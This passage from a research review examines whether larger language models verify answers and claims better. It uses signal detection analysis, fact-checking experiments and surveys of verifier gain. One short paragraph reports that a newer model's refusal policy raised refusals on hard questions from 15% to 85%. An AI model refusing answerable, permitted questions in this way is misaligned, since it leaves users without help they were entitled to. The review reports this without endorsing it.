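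### Knowing what counts as correct

Zheng and colleagues may have meant something like the task criterion. They described fine-tuning as "transferring domain-specific verification knowledge to small models", which sounds more like learning how to judge answers than learning chemistry.

If general models lack the criterion, stating it in the prompt should help. Zheng and colleagues' longer prompt states it, but that prompt helped all three general models on only one of the two benchmarks, and it differs from the shorter prompt in other ways. A cleaner test would add or remove a single rule, such as whether a name may stand in for a formula, and compare results only on the items that rule affects.

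A missing criterion could also explain why size has an effect only after training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, which have only had pretraining, with thousands of models that developers had trained further. Base models scored close to the best further-trained models with similar pretraining compute on a test that relies heavily on knowledge, but far below them on instruction-following and difficult mathematics. Base models with more pretraining compute also sometimes did worse than those with less, whereas the best scores after further training rose much more steadily with compute.

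If verification is more like following instructions than recalling facts, larger models may have an advantage that appears only after suitable training. The released Qwen3 models have had a lot of general post-training, but perhaps little training in judging whether answers are equivalent. None of the six benchmarks in that comparison tests verification, so its similarity to instruction following remains a conjecture.

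### Separating right from wrong

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a verifier separates right answers from wrong ones and how much support it requires before accepting an answer. It assumes the verifier gives each answer an internal score. Suppose the scores of wrong answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and those of right answers follow N(*d*,1). The distance *d* measures separation. The verifier accepts every answer that scores above a threshold *c*.

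Let Φ(*x*) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The verifier accepts a share Φ(*d* − *c*) of right items and rejects a share Φ(*c*) of wrong ones, so

balanced accuracy = ½ [Φ(*d* − *c*) + Φ(*c*)].

This is highest when *c* = *d*/2, halfway between the two means. The figures below illustrate the formula and are not measurements of any model.

| Verifier | *d* | *c* | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Balanced accuracy |
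|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 1.0 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| Larger, strict threshold | 1.5 | 2.0 | 69.1% | 2.3% | 64.3% |
| Larger, best threshold | 1.5 | 0.75 | 22.7% | 22.7% | 77.3% |

The larger verifier separates the items better but scores almost five points lower, because it rejects most of the right answers. Moving its threshold adds 13 points without further training. The larger verifier scores higher than the smaller one whenever *c* lies between about −0.18 and 1.68, so the threshold has to be quite far off to cancel the advantage completely.

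If a verifier accepts a share *t* of right items and a share *f* of wrong ones, we can estimate *d* as *z*(*t*) − *z*(*f*) and *c* as −*z*(*f*), where *z* is the inverse of Φ. In the citation study by Kim and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 95% of real citations and 52.4% of invented ones, so *d* is about 1.6. Its balanced accuracy was 71%, and the formula gives 79% at the best threshold.

The same method allows a rough test on VerifierBench, for which Zheng and colleagues published both accuracy and F1. If right answers are the target class for F1, the two scores determine how many right answers each model accepted. Comparing these counts across models shows that the 2,817 items include about 1,325 right answers and 1,492 wrong ones, which is enough to calculate each model's error rates.

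| Model | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | *d* | Balanced accuracy | At the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9% | 21% | 2.1 | 84.8% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 19% | 2.2 | 85.9% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 9% | 14% | 2.4 | 88.5% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | under 1% | over 3.4 | 91.3% | over 95% |

Separation grew slowly with size in the Qwen3 series, and all three thresholds were close to the best one. Misplaced thresholds lowered these models' scores by less than a point, so they can't explain why size helped so little on this benchmark. GPT-5 appears to have been too strict and might have gained about four points from a looser threshold, although that estimate rests on only a handful of false acceptances. If F1 were calculated with wrong answers as the target class, the two error columns would swap but the number of points lost would stay the same. SCI-VerifyBench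 has no published F1 scores, so a misplaced threshold remains a possible explanation there.

Broader evidence suggests that size and threshold can vary separately. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether an action was warranted, such as using a humidifier in a very dry or a dangerously wet room. They call the decision threshold the "criterion". Separation generally rose with size within a family, and in the Qwen3 series it grew by about 70% from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The threshold depended more on the particular model. Of two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, identical in size, one was too reluctant to act and the other too ready. A verifier also has to turn uncertain evidence into a yes or no, although this task is not verification.

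The experiments also suggest how much correcting the threshold can achieve. Dong and colleagues trained four overcautious models to act more readily, which raised accuracy on new questions by one to five points without significantly changing separation. Training on correct labels also improved separation and raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points. In some models, the apparent caution was mostly a preference for the word "No", which showed up when the question was reversed, for example to "Is using the tool a mistake?" Asking a verifier whether an answer is wrong, instead of whether it is right, would test for a similar preference.

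*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) ran three models through 168,000 trials and found that changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, changed both separation and threshold. Adjusting temperature is therefore a poor way to move the threshold without also changing separation.

A model can also refuse to answer. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on one tier of difficult questions the refusal rate rose from 15% to 85%. The paper attributes the drop to refusal policy rather than lost knowledge. If a study counts refusals as errors, it could therefore underestimate what a model knows.

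### Predicting scores on single tasks

A flat score on one benchmark may not need an explanation specific to verification. As models grow, they steadily improve at predicting held-out text (measured as pretraining loss), but their scores on individual tasks improve less reliably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores rose then fell, jumped suddenly, fell, varied erratically or showed no trend.

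The experimental set-up mattered as well as the task. As scale increased, scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in one study but improved steadily in another that used a different number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues drew on existing experiments and acknowledged that better methods might make the trends more regular.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, challenged the view that task scores are unpredictable. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted −log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α, where *Q* is accuracy (rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero), *C* is training compute, and *A* and α are constants for each benchmark. When fitted to smaller runs, the formula predicted accuracy on 12 benchmarks for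 runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of about two points. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also found that average accuracy over five tasks followed a single curve when plotted against loss, although an average can be smooth even when some of the tasks in it are not.

The disagreement is partly about what is held constant as model size changes. Krajewski and colleagues fitted this formula with a constant mix of training data and a constant ratio of training tokens to parameters. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this debate, cites evidence that loss tracks capability across changes in scale and architecture as long as the pretraining data stay the same. Developers of released models rarely hold everything but size constant. In the Qwen3 series, the smaller models learned partly by imitating larger ones, which may have narrowed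 the gap on verification as on other tasks.

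## Fact-checking experiments that control the evidence

If larger verifiers did better only because they stored more facts, giving every model the relevant facts should remove most of their advantage. Fact-checking suits this test because researchers can choose which passages accompany each claim. Any remaining difference between model sizes should then come mostly from how the models interpret the passages and how readily they give a definite verdict.

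### The same evidence for two model sizes

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a public collection of real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. AVeriTeC's annotators had written questions about each claim, answered them from web sources and chosen one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, or conflicting evidence. For each claim, the team assembled a packet, usually of eight passages, that combined the annotators' questions and answers for that claim with items on similar topics written for other claims. Every model received the same packet and prompt and could not search for anything else.

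The main size comparison was between two Qwen 3.5 models. The 9B model was right on 186 claims and the 27B model on 156, so the smaller model led by 10.0 percentage points (95% interval 4.7 to 15.3).

| | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all 300 claims | 186 | 156 |
| Correct, 105 supported claims | 72 | 44 |
| Correct, 105 refuted claims | 74 | 73 |
| Correct, 45 claims with not enough information | 33 | 38 |
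| Correct, 45 claims with conflicting evidence | 7 | 1 |
| Answered "not enough information" | 93 | 151 |
| Gave another verdict | 203 | 146 |
| Share of those other verdicts that were right | 75% | 81% |

The larger model did worse because it answered "not enough information" much more often, on 151 claims against 93 for the smaller one. When it gave a definite verdict, it was right slightly more often, 81% of the time against 75%. That difference is within what chance could produce on samples of this size, and a model that skips difficult claims should do better on the rest anyway. There is therefore little sign that the larger model interpreted the evidence better.

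Almost all of the loss was on supported claims, where the larger model got 28 fewer right; the two models were nearly level on refuted claims. The prompt's wording may explain this. Under its rules, a claim counted as "supported" only if the passages established all of it, but as "refuted" if they contradicted any part. A model that applies these rules strictly will reject more supported claims without necessarily missing more refuted ones.

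According to one claim, two named men threw bacon at a mosque and were sentenced to eight months in jail. The packet described the attack and the jail terms but did not name the men. The 9B model accepted the claim and called the missing names "a minor gap". The 27B model answered "not enough information" because nothing linked those names to the event. The annotators had marked the claim as supported. Pavlíček and colleagues concluded that the larger models applied the instruction more strictly than the annotators applied their own standard. The low score is therefore partly due to a difference between the prompt and the labels in how much a passage has to establish.

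The team also ran both models on packets that contained only passages written for other claims, where the sensible answer is usually "not enough information". The 9B model gave a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims and the 27B model on 21, so the larger model's tendency to give fewer verdicts helped it here.

Comparing the two conditions gives a rough signal-detection estimate of how well each model tells a packet with the annotated evidence from one without it. The 9B and 27B models were about equally good at this, with separations of about 1.5 and 1.4, but the 27B model had a higher threshold for deciding, at about 1.5 compared with 1.1. The estimate is rough because some of the annotated evidence was never decisive, and some of the supposedly unrelated passages were relevant to the claim.

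### How far the result extends

The larger model's weakness had more effect on the results because the sample contained equal numbers of supported and refuted claims. Of 200 claims that the same team had earlier drawn from AVeriTeC, 63% were refuted and only 19% were supported. If each model kept its accuracy on each type of claim, the gap between them with that mix would shrink from ten points to about five, a difference that chance could plausibly produce with this many claims.

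The team also stored the models' parameters at four-bit precision, which saves memory but can change a model's answers, and switched off reasoning before the verdict. Each model judged each packet once. When the team ran the 9B model five times with the passages in different orders and took the majority verdict, it was right on 196 claims instead of 186. The verdict went from wrong to right or from right to wrong on 8% of the claims, so passage order alone has a noticeable effect.

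Only the Qwen family had two sizes in the comparison. Gemma 4 31B was right on 157 claims and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B on 99, and both gave fewer verdicts than the 9B Qwen model. Gemma and the larger Qwen model were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of these. The tendency to leave claims undecided is therefore not limited to one developer's model, though the strict prompt that all the models shared may explain it.

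Pavlíček and colleagues also cited question-answering research that found the opposite pattern, with larger models tending to answer from insufficient evidence and smaller ones tending to abstain. They warned against treating the larger models' reluctance in their own experiment as a general effect of size.

### One model with three kinds of evidence

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, kept the model and prompt the same and changed only the evidence. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 each claim by itself, then with passages found by a TF-IDF search, and finally with the evidence that human annotators had attached to it. TF-IDF ranks documents by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight. The claims came from AVeriTeC and from ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media claims about the climate with scientific abstracts.

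| Evidence | AVeriTeC, 63 claims | ClimateCheck, 55 claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved by search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Supplied by annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, one model's accuracy varied by 49 points depending on the evidence it received. Usmanova and colleagues concluded that retrieval, rather than the model's reasoning, limited accuracy. Letting the model request a second round of searching raised accuracy only slightly on AVeriTeC, to 47.6%, and lowered it on ClimateCheck, to 56.4%.

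The samples are too small to support every comparison in the table. With retrieved passages, the model got 27 fewer AVeriTeC claims right than with no evidence, which is far too many to be due to chance. But on ClimateCheck it got only five fewer right, and annotated evidence improved on no evidence by only four claims on AVeriTeC and one on ClimateCheck. The experiment clearly shows that poor evidence can greatly reduce accuracy, but not that good evidence is better than none for this model.

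Memorisation may explain why the model did so well without evidence. AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks, and the dataset has been public since 2023, so a recent model's training data could include both the claims and their verdicts. The model could also have worked out the answers from general knowledge of the subject, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Testing the model on claims that fact-checkers first investigated after its training data ended would help to separate them.

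The wording of a claim can also reveal its label. A simple classifier trained only on the text of the claims scored 60.2% on ClimateCheck, compared with 34.9% for random guessing, so Claude's 69.1% without evidence is less impressive than it looks. The same classifier scored 55.2% on AVeriTeC, much further below Claude's 81.0%, so wording is unlikely to explain most of that result.

Some of the accuracy lost when retrieved passages are added may come from how the claims are labelled. AVeriTeC's labels reflect what the annotators concluded from their own evidence, so a label stays the same even if a search returns something irrelevant. The prompts Usmanova and colleagues published for other models define "not enough information" as insufficient evidence to decide. If Claude followed a similar rule, it would be marked wrong each time it correctly answered that the passages didn't settle a refuted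 claim. When Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the evidence, they treated the same behaviour as the expected one. The published accuracy figures don't separate such answers from misreadings of the passages.

### What evidence does to the gap between sizes

Usmanova and colleagues also tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 on four benchmarks. The two additional benchmarks were SciFact, which contains biomedical claims written by experts, and ClimateFEVER, which pairs climate claims with sentences from Wikipedia. Comparing the two sizes shows more directly whether evidence narrows the gap between a small model and a large one.

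| Benchmark | 8B, no evidence | 70B, no evidence | 8B, retrieved | 70B, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 31.0% | 64.0% | 52.6% | 70.8% |
| SciFact | 46.0% | 47.0% | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| ClimateCheck | 52.6% | 53.9% | 28.2% | 34.5% |
| ClimateFEVER | 39.0% | 24.0% | 42.9% | 44.2% |

On AVeriTeC, the 70B model led the 8B model by 33 points without evidence and by 18 with retrieved passages. Replacing those passages with annotated evidence added 16 points for the 8B model and 14 for the 70B model, leaving a lead of about 16. The lead should shrink roughly like this if missing facts cause part of the gap. The 8B model gained more from the evidence because it knew less to begin with. The remaining lead could come from better reading, better decisions, or what the larger model still remembered about the claims.

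The other benchmarks don't follow this pattern. On SciFact, the two models scored within a point of each other with or without retrieved passages, and annotated evidence raised both scores by almost the same amount. On ClimateFEVER, the larger model did much worse than the smaller one without evidence. It labelled more than 85% of the claims as refuted, although fewer than 20% were, and this strong bias probably masked any relevant knowledge it had. Retrieved passages brought its score level with the smaller model's.

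Usmanova and colleagues treated gaps of less than about five points in this table as possible label noise. They had two Claude models review 40 of the errors, and both marked 38% as labelling mistakes or debatable cases. The 70B model ran at four-bit precision to fit in memory, which may have lowered its scores.

### Biomedical claims with and without retrieval

Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, tested a longer series of model sizes on 1,752 health claims from five sources, with each claim labelled supported, contradicted or unaddressed. The models judged the claims first from memory and then with abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. All models received the same abstracts for a given claim.

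The table shows macro-F1 scores for the Qwen3.5 series. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts. The first two columns of scores are from a plain prompt with no worked examples. The last two are averages over all four prompts that Deka and Singh tried.

| Model | Plain prompt, no retrieval | Plain prompt, retrieval | Four prompts, no retrieval | Four prompts, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
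| 2B | 0.318 | 0.320 | 0.333 | 0.359 |
| 4B | 0.418 | 0.355 | 0.381 | 0.371 |
| 9B | 0.431 | 0.431 | 0.399 | 0.415 |
| 27B | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.436 | 0.405 |

When the models answered from memory, their scores rose with every increase in size. With retrieved abstracts, the score peaked at 9B and then fell. Retrieval helped the smallest model on average and hurt the largest, so the gain from 2B to 27B dropped from 0.103 to 0.046. Retrieval also narrowed the gap between the Gemma 4 models, but by less. The 31B model led the smallest by 0.072 without retrieval and by 0.055 with it.

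The search often retrieved the wrong abstracts. For 477 claims whose original source was a known PubMed article, that article appeared in the top ten results only about 22% of the time. Nearly all the successes came from PubMedQA, a set of questions based on PubMed abstracts. Many of the other claims came from news reports or public-health fact-checks. One blamed a congressional train crash on a "Deep State" plot, which no biomedical abstract could settle. A 27B Qwen model correctly labelled this claim "contradicted" when relying on its own knowledge, but changed its verdict to "unaddressed" after reading the abstracts.

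The gap between small and large models can therefore shrink for two reasons. Good evidence can supply what the small model lacks, as may have happened with Llama on AVeriTeC, so that both models improve but the small one improves more. Poor evidence can stop the large model from using its own knowledge, so that it performs worse, as Qwen3.5-27B did.

Good evidence mattered far more than model size. In three runs where models gave only a verdict, the average macro-F1 was 0.331 from the claim alone, 0.343 with retrieved abstracts and 0.648 with the reference evidence. Replacing retrieved abstracts with reference evidence raised the score about three times as much as going from 2B to 27B without retrieval. Deka and Singh reported these runs as an average, so we can't tell from it whether larger models made better use of the reference evidence.

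They concluded that "model scale alone is not the central story", partly because some large models produced invalid labels or copied the output template. That is fair for all their systems together, but it understates how steadily scores rose with size in the Qwen3.5 series without retrieval. Their size tables also list mixture-of-experts models by active parameters. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B therefore appears as a 3B model, though it averaged 0.411 without retrieval, more than the dense 9B model. By total parameters, it would be the largest Qwen3.5 model, yet it scored below the 27B one.

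The plain prompt allows the cleanest comparison of results with and without retrieval, because the worked examples in some of the other prompts were shorter when retrieval was on. With that prompt, the 27B model was 2.4 points more accurate than the 9B model without retrieval but 4.5 points less accurate with it. The 4.5-point deficit is clearer than the 2.4-point lead, because the margin of error for a test of this length is around 2.3 points.

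### Prompts tuned on one model size

*CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) compares two sizes of Qwen2.5 in a system that checks spoken claims against official rules. The system runs on a local computer and retrieves the rules most relevant to each claim. The model is prompted to restate the claim, choose and quote one of those rules, and report whether the claim and the rule are the same, different or unrelated. A program then converts that comparison into a verdict of supported, contradicted or not covered.

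For the main test, the team wrote 141 claims that might come up at a traffic stop. They counted an error as serious if the system called a supported claim contradicted, or the reverse.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.1% | 83.0% |
| Serious errors | 5 | 13 |
| Claims given a supported or contradicted verdict | 72% | 82% |
| Contradicted claims caught | 66% | 88% |

The 14B model was slightly more accurate overall and caught many more false claims. It corrected all five of the 7B model's serious errors but made 13 that the 7B model did not, mostly by comparing the wording too strictly. For example, it rejected the claim that the legal limit for drink-driving in Florida is "point oh eight" because the statute calls 0.08 an "unlawful blood-alcohol level". If the two models were equally prone to serious errors, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 5 would still occur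 about 10% of the time, so the difference may be due to chance.

Strict reading had the opposite effect in the AVeriTeC experiment, where the 27B model gave fewer verdicts than a smaller model from the same family. This is probably because the two experiments offered different answers. The AVeriTeC experiment counted a small mismatch between claim and passage as missing evidence. In CLAIMGATE, the 14B model could report the same kind of mismatch as "different", which the program turned into "contradicted". A model that reads strictly can therefore appear too cautious or too confident, depending on its instructions.

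In both experiments, the researchers had also developed the prompt on the smaller model. Forcha and colleagues first used a prompt that asked directly for a verdict, and the 7B model made 13 serious errors on the same 141 claims. Their later prompt cut this to five. They then gave that prompt, without adjusting it, to the 14B model, which made 13. Improving the prompt therefore made as much difference to the 7B model's errors as the gap between the two sizes. Storing the 7B model's parameters at three bits instead of four also raised its serious errors to 13, so numerical precision can matter just as much.

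Choosing a prompt this way gives the smaller model a head start, which a simple model can estimate. Suppose a developer tries *k* prompts on the small model and keeps the best. If the effects of the prompts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, the winner should beat the average prompt by *s* × *m*, where *m* is the expected maximum of *k* standard normal draws. If a prompt's effects on the two models have correlation ρ and the same spread, the larger model gets only a share ρ of that gain. The small model's head start is then

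(1 − ρ) × *s* × *m*.

With five prompts, *m* is about 1.16. If *s* is 3 points and ρ is 0.5, the head start is about 1.7 points. This is only an illustration, but even a modest head start could hide a small advantage for the larger model. The head start would grow if the developer tried more prompts, or if models of different sizes responded to them very differently.

In the biomedical experiment, a researcher who tried only one of the four prompts could have reported that the larger model was better, worse or about the same. Without retrieval, Qwen3.5-27B led the 9B model by 0.011 to 0.060, depending on the prompt. With retrieval, it ranged from 0.007 ahead to 0.038 behind.

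Pavlíček and colleagues acknowledged that a prompt tuned for the 27B model might close its ten-point gap, but they did not test one. For a fairer comparison, researchers could try the same number of prompts for each model size on separate development claims and use the best one for each. Alternatively, they could fix several prompts in advance and report results for all of them.

### Separating reading and deciding from recall

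Supplying evidence lets researchers separate a verifier's errors by cause. In CLAIMGATE, the 7B model was 59.6% accurate from memory and made 20 serious errors. With retrieved rules, its accuracy rose to 80.1% and its serious errors fell to five. When the team always included the correct rule among those shown, accuracy reached 85.8%, with seven serious errors. Retrieval mostly corrects failures of recall, while guaranteeing the correct rule corrects failures of search. Most of the remaining errors must come from misreading the rule or drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

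One of the model's errors with retrieved rules was of this kind. It accepted the claim that the speed limit in a Texas alley is 30 miles per hour while quoting the rule's limit of "15 miles per hour in an alley". Knowing more traffic law would not have helped, because the right number was already in its answer.

Providing evidence reduces a model's need for recall, but recall can still influence the verdict, especially if the model has seen the claim before. In the AVeriTeC experiment, the 27B model gave 21 verdicts without the annotated evidence, and 17 of them matched the label. Some of the unrelated passages may have helped, but the model may also have remembered answers despite an instruction to use only the passages.

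When a model declines to answer despite having good evidence, accuracy alone can't show whether it misunderstood the passage or needed more proof to decide. To tell which, an experiment must also test the model on passages that don't settle the claim. The AVeriTeC experiment included both conditions, and the results suggest that the two Qwen models differed mainly in how readily they decided. A gap in stored facts would not explain why the larger model did worse.

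A comparable experiment on scientific answer checking would put the relevant fact or rule in every model's prompt, for example that CCO and OCC describe the same molecule. It would then measure how much of the gap between larger and smaller models remained.

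## Surveys of many models checking solutions without an answer key

Verifiers in the fact-checking experiments had the relevant evidence, but a verifier checking a model's solution to a new problem may have neither evidence nor a reference answer. Several teams have surveyed how well models of many sizes judge such solutions. The results depend on both the verifier and the model that wrote the solutions.

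### Thirty-seven models on nine tasks

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models both as solvers, which write the solutions, and as verifiers, which check them. The problems came from nine datasets. Two contain school and competition mathematics, and four contain questions on common sense, science and social science. The team generated the other three, which contain Sudoku grids, multiplications of 4 × 4 matrices, and 3SAT logic puzzles, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Every verifier received the same prompt and reasoned before giving its verdict.

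The size analysis covers the 21 post-trained models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and come from four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and a set of small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Larger verifiers were consistently more accurate and rejected fewer correct solutions. Their false acceptance rates changed less consistently with size, but often rose.

Lu and colleagues distinguished three settings: self-checking, where a model judges its own solutions; same-family checking, where it judges solutions from other models in its family; and cross-family checking, where it judges solutions from models in other families. Verifiers that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong solutions in self-checking and same-family checking, but slightly fewer in cross-family checking.

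When a model checks its own solutions, the rise in accuracy is weak evidence of better checking. A verifier that accepts everything is as accurate as the solver, because it is right whenever the solver is. Larger models solve more problems, so their self-checking accuracy would rise with size even if they never rejected anything. Cross-family checking avoids this problem because verifiers of different sizes, such as the Qwen3 models, all judge the same solvers from other families.

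### Why a more accurate verifier can help less

People often use a verifier to choose among a solver's attempts. In rejection sampling, the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts a solution. With enough attempts, the share of accepted solutions that are right should approach the verifier's precision. Lu and colleagues therefore defined verifier gain as this precision minus the solver's accuracy.

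Suppose a solver writes 1,000 solutions and gets 80% of them right. Verifier A accepts 85% of the right solutions and 30% of the wrong ones. Verifier B is more lenient and accepts 98% of the right solutions and 50% of the wrong ones.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted, of 800 | 680 | 784 |
| Wrong solutions accepted, of 200 | 60 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 82.0% | 88.4% |
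| Precision of acceptances | 91.9% | 88.7% |
| Verifier gain | 11.9 points | 8.7 points |

B is more accurate because most of the solutions are right and it recognises nearly all of them. But A is more useful because it accepts fewer wrong solutions. Rejecting a right solution only leads to another attempt, whereas accepting a wrong one ends the search with a wrong answer. Larger verifiers in the survey often rejected fewer right solutions but accepted more wrong ones. A verifier that changes in this way can become more accurate but less useful.

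For a solver with accuracy *s* and a verifier that accepts a share *t* of right solutions and *f* of wrong ones,

precision = *st* / [*st* + (1 − *s*)*f*].

The odds that an accepted solution is right are therefore the solver's own odds multiplied by *t*/*f*, which is 2.8 for A and 2.0 for B. Gain also depends on how accurate the solver already is. With the same error rates, A would raise accuracy by 24 points for a solver that is right half the time but by only 3 points for one that is right 95% of the time. In self-checking, this effect alone can make gain fall as models grow.

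Verifier gain does not account for the number of attempts the solver needs. A very strict verifier that accepted 20% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones would have a gain of 17.6 points, but the solver would need about six attempts per accepted solution, compared with 1.4 for A.

The measure can also overestimate the improvement if the solver is good at some problems and very poor at others. Suppose the solver's 80% accuracy comes from being right 99% of the time on four fifths of the problems and 4% of the time on the rest. Overall, 91.9% of the solutions Verifier A accepts would still be correct, but rejection sampling would raise accuracy only to about 82%, because nearly every accepted solution to the hard problems would still be wrong. Lu and colleagues compared predicted and actual gains for 144 pairs of solvers and verifiers. The two correlated, more strongly when the solver had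 ten attempts than when it had three. Gain is therefore a reasonable way to rank pairs, but it may not accurately predict the improvement for any one pair.

### Solutions that resemble the verifier's own

For the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, gains were largest in cross-family checking, smaller within a family and minimal in self-checking. To find out why, Lu and colleagues used a separate model that converts text into vectors to measure how similar the solver's and verifier's solutions were. Verifiers accepted incorrect solutions more often when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. In cross-family pairs, gains also fell as similarity rose.

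They interpret this as a bias towards familiar reasoning. Alternatively, two models with similar solutions may make the same mistakes, so a verifier that re-solves the problem arrives at the solver's wrong answer and accepts it. Similarity may also be higher between strong models, whose mistakes are harder to spot anyway.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these causes in a test on medical images. Six models that read both images and text judged their own and one another's wrong answers without being told which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six still accepted their own errors more readily, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for other models' errors. A model that accepted half of other models' errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

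Jin and colleagues also asked the models to answer the questions again without seeing the wrong answers they had judged. In 79% of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it. Much of the apparent favouritism may therefore come from repeating a mistake, which hiding the author's identity can't prevent.

A verifier from another model family can still make the same mistakes as the solver. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both err, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they share a developer or a base architecture, or if both are accurate overall. The 37-model survey counts a DeepSeek verifier judging a Qwen2.5 solution as cross-family, although its DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model.

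### Compute and the generation-verification gap

Earlier evidence was more favourable to scale. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether base models could improve by checking their own answers. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers that pass the check minus the accuracy of all the answers, averaged over questions. They also defined a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. Raising accuracy on a question from 90% to 95% gives an absolute gap of 5 percentage points and a relative gap of 50%.

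The team sampled 128 answers per question on two mathematics benchmarks. With some methods of checking, such as asking the model to reason and then give a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew with pretraining compute, and each doubling of compute appeared to add about the same amount within a model family. The absolute gap did not follow this trend. When Qwen2 models judged answers by the probability they gave to the word "Correct", the absolute gap was 3.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 5.3 at 1.5 billion and 2.4 at 72 billion. The largest model solved more questions, so it had fewer errors to remove.

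Very small models often gained nothing from checking themselves, even when they solved some of the problems. The threshold was sharper on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, where Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained almost nothing from checking. The 72B model solved only 8.8% of the puzzles at first, but checking added 17 points. A completed grid is easy to check in principle, but the smaller models could not do it reliably enough to benefit.

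On factual questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, checking never added as much as one percentage point, even though accuracy rose from 13.9% for the 1.5B Qwen2 model to 41.5% for the 72B one. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model that doesn't know a fact has little to check it against. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which traces how factual checking develops, argues that the result doesn't show there is no gap for facts. The 37-model survey similarly found higher gains in mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT than on questions that depend on knowledge. Gains were also lower in matrix multiplication, where checking an answer takes about as much work as finding it.

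### Why newer reasoning models gain little from checking themselves

Song and colleagues found that self-checking improved with compute, while Lu and colleagues found almost no gain from it in Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families they tested. Lu and colleagues measured verifier gain, which is absolute, whereas Song and colleagues found steady growth only in the relative gap. Song and colleagues also used base models from older families, and Lu and colleagues likewise found larger self-checking gains in the older families they tested, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

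Lu and colleagues suggested that the newer models already check their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If the newer models do check as they solve, a second check would mostly repeat the first, and the remaining errors would be ones the first check missed.

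This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only four model families. A word such as "wait" doesn't show that a useful check took place, and the newer models also have less room to improve because they solve more problems. Comparing the Qwen models with their base versions gives somewhat better evidence. Post-training made them much better solvers, and it raised false acceptances and lowered gain in self-checking. Cross-family gain, however, rose in both Qwen families, most clearly in Qwen3.

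Lu and colleagues attribute these changes mainly to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, but that explanation doesn't fit Qwen3 well. The survey compares five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with their base versions. The Qwen Team distilled all five from larger models, so the comparison mostly shows how imitating a reasoning model affects a verifier.

### Hard problems and strong solvers

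In a second survey, *Variation in Verification* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026), Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined when a stronger verifier is worth having. They had 15 models judge one another's solutions to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team defined a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

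Problem difficulty mainly affected how verifiers judged correct solutions. They accepted more of these on easy problems than on hard ones, while their ability to catch wrong solutions showed no clear trend. Their written explanations suggest that this is because verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which are the same colour, and the bags end up with the same contents if he returns either of those two, so the probability is 1/3. A small Qwen model got this right, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer. On hard problems, the verifier made a mistake of this kind in its own solution in 39% of false rejections.

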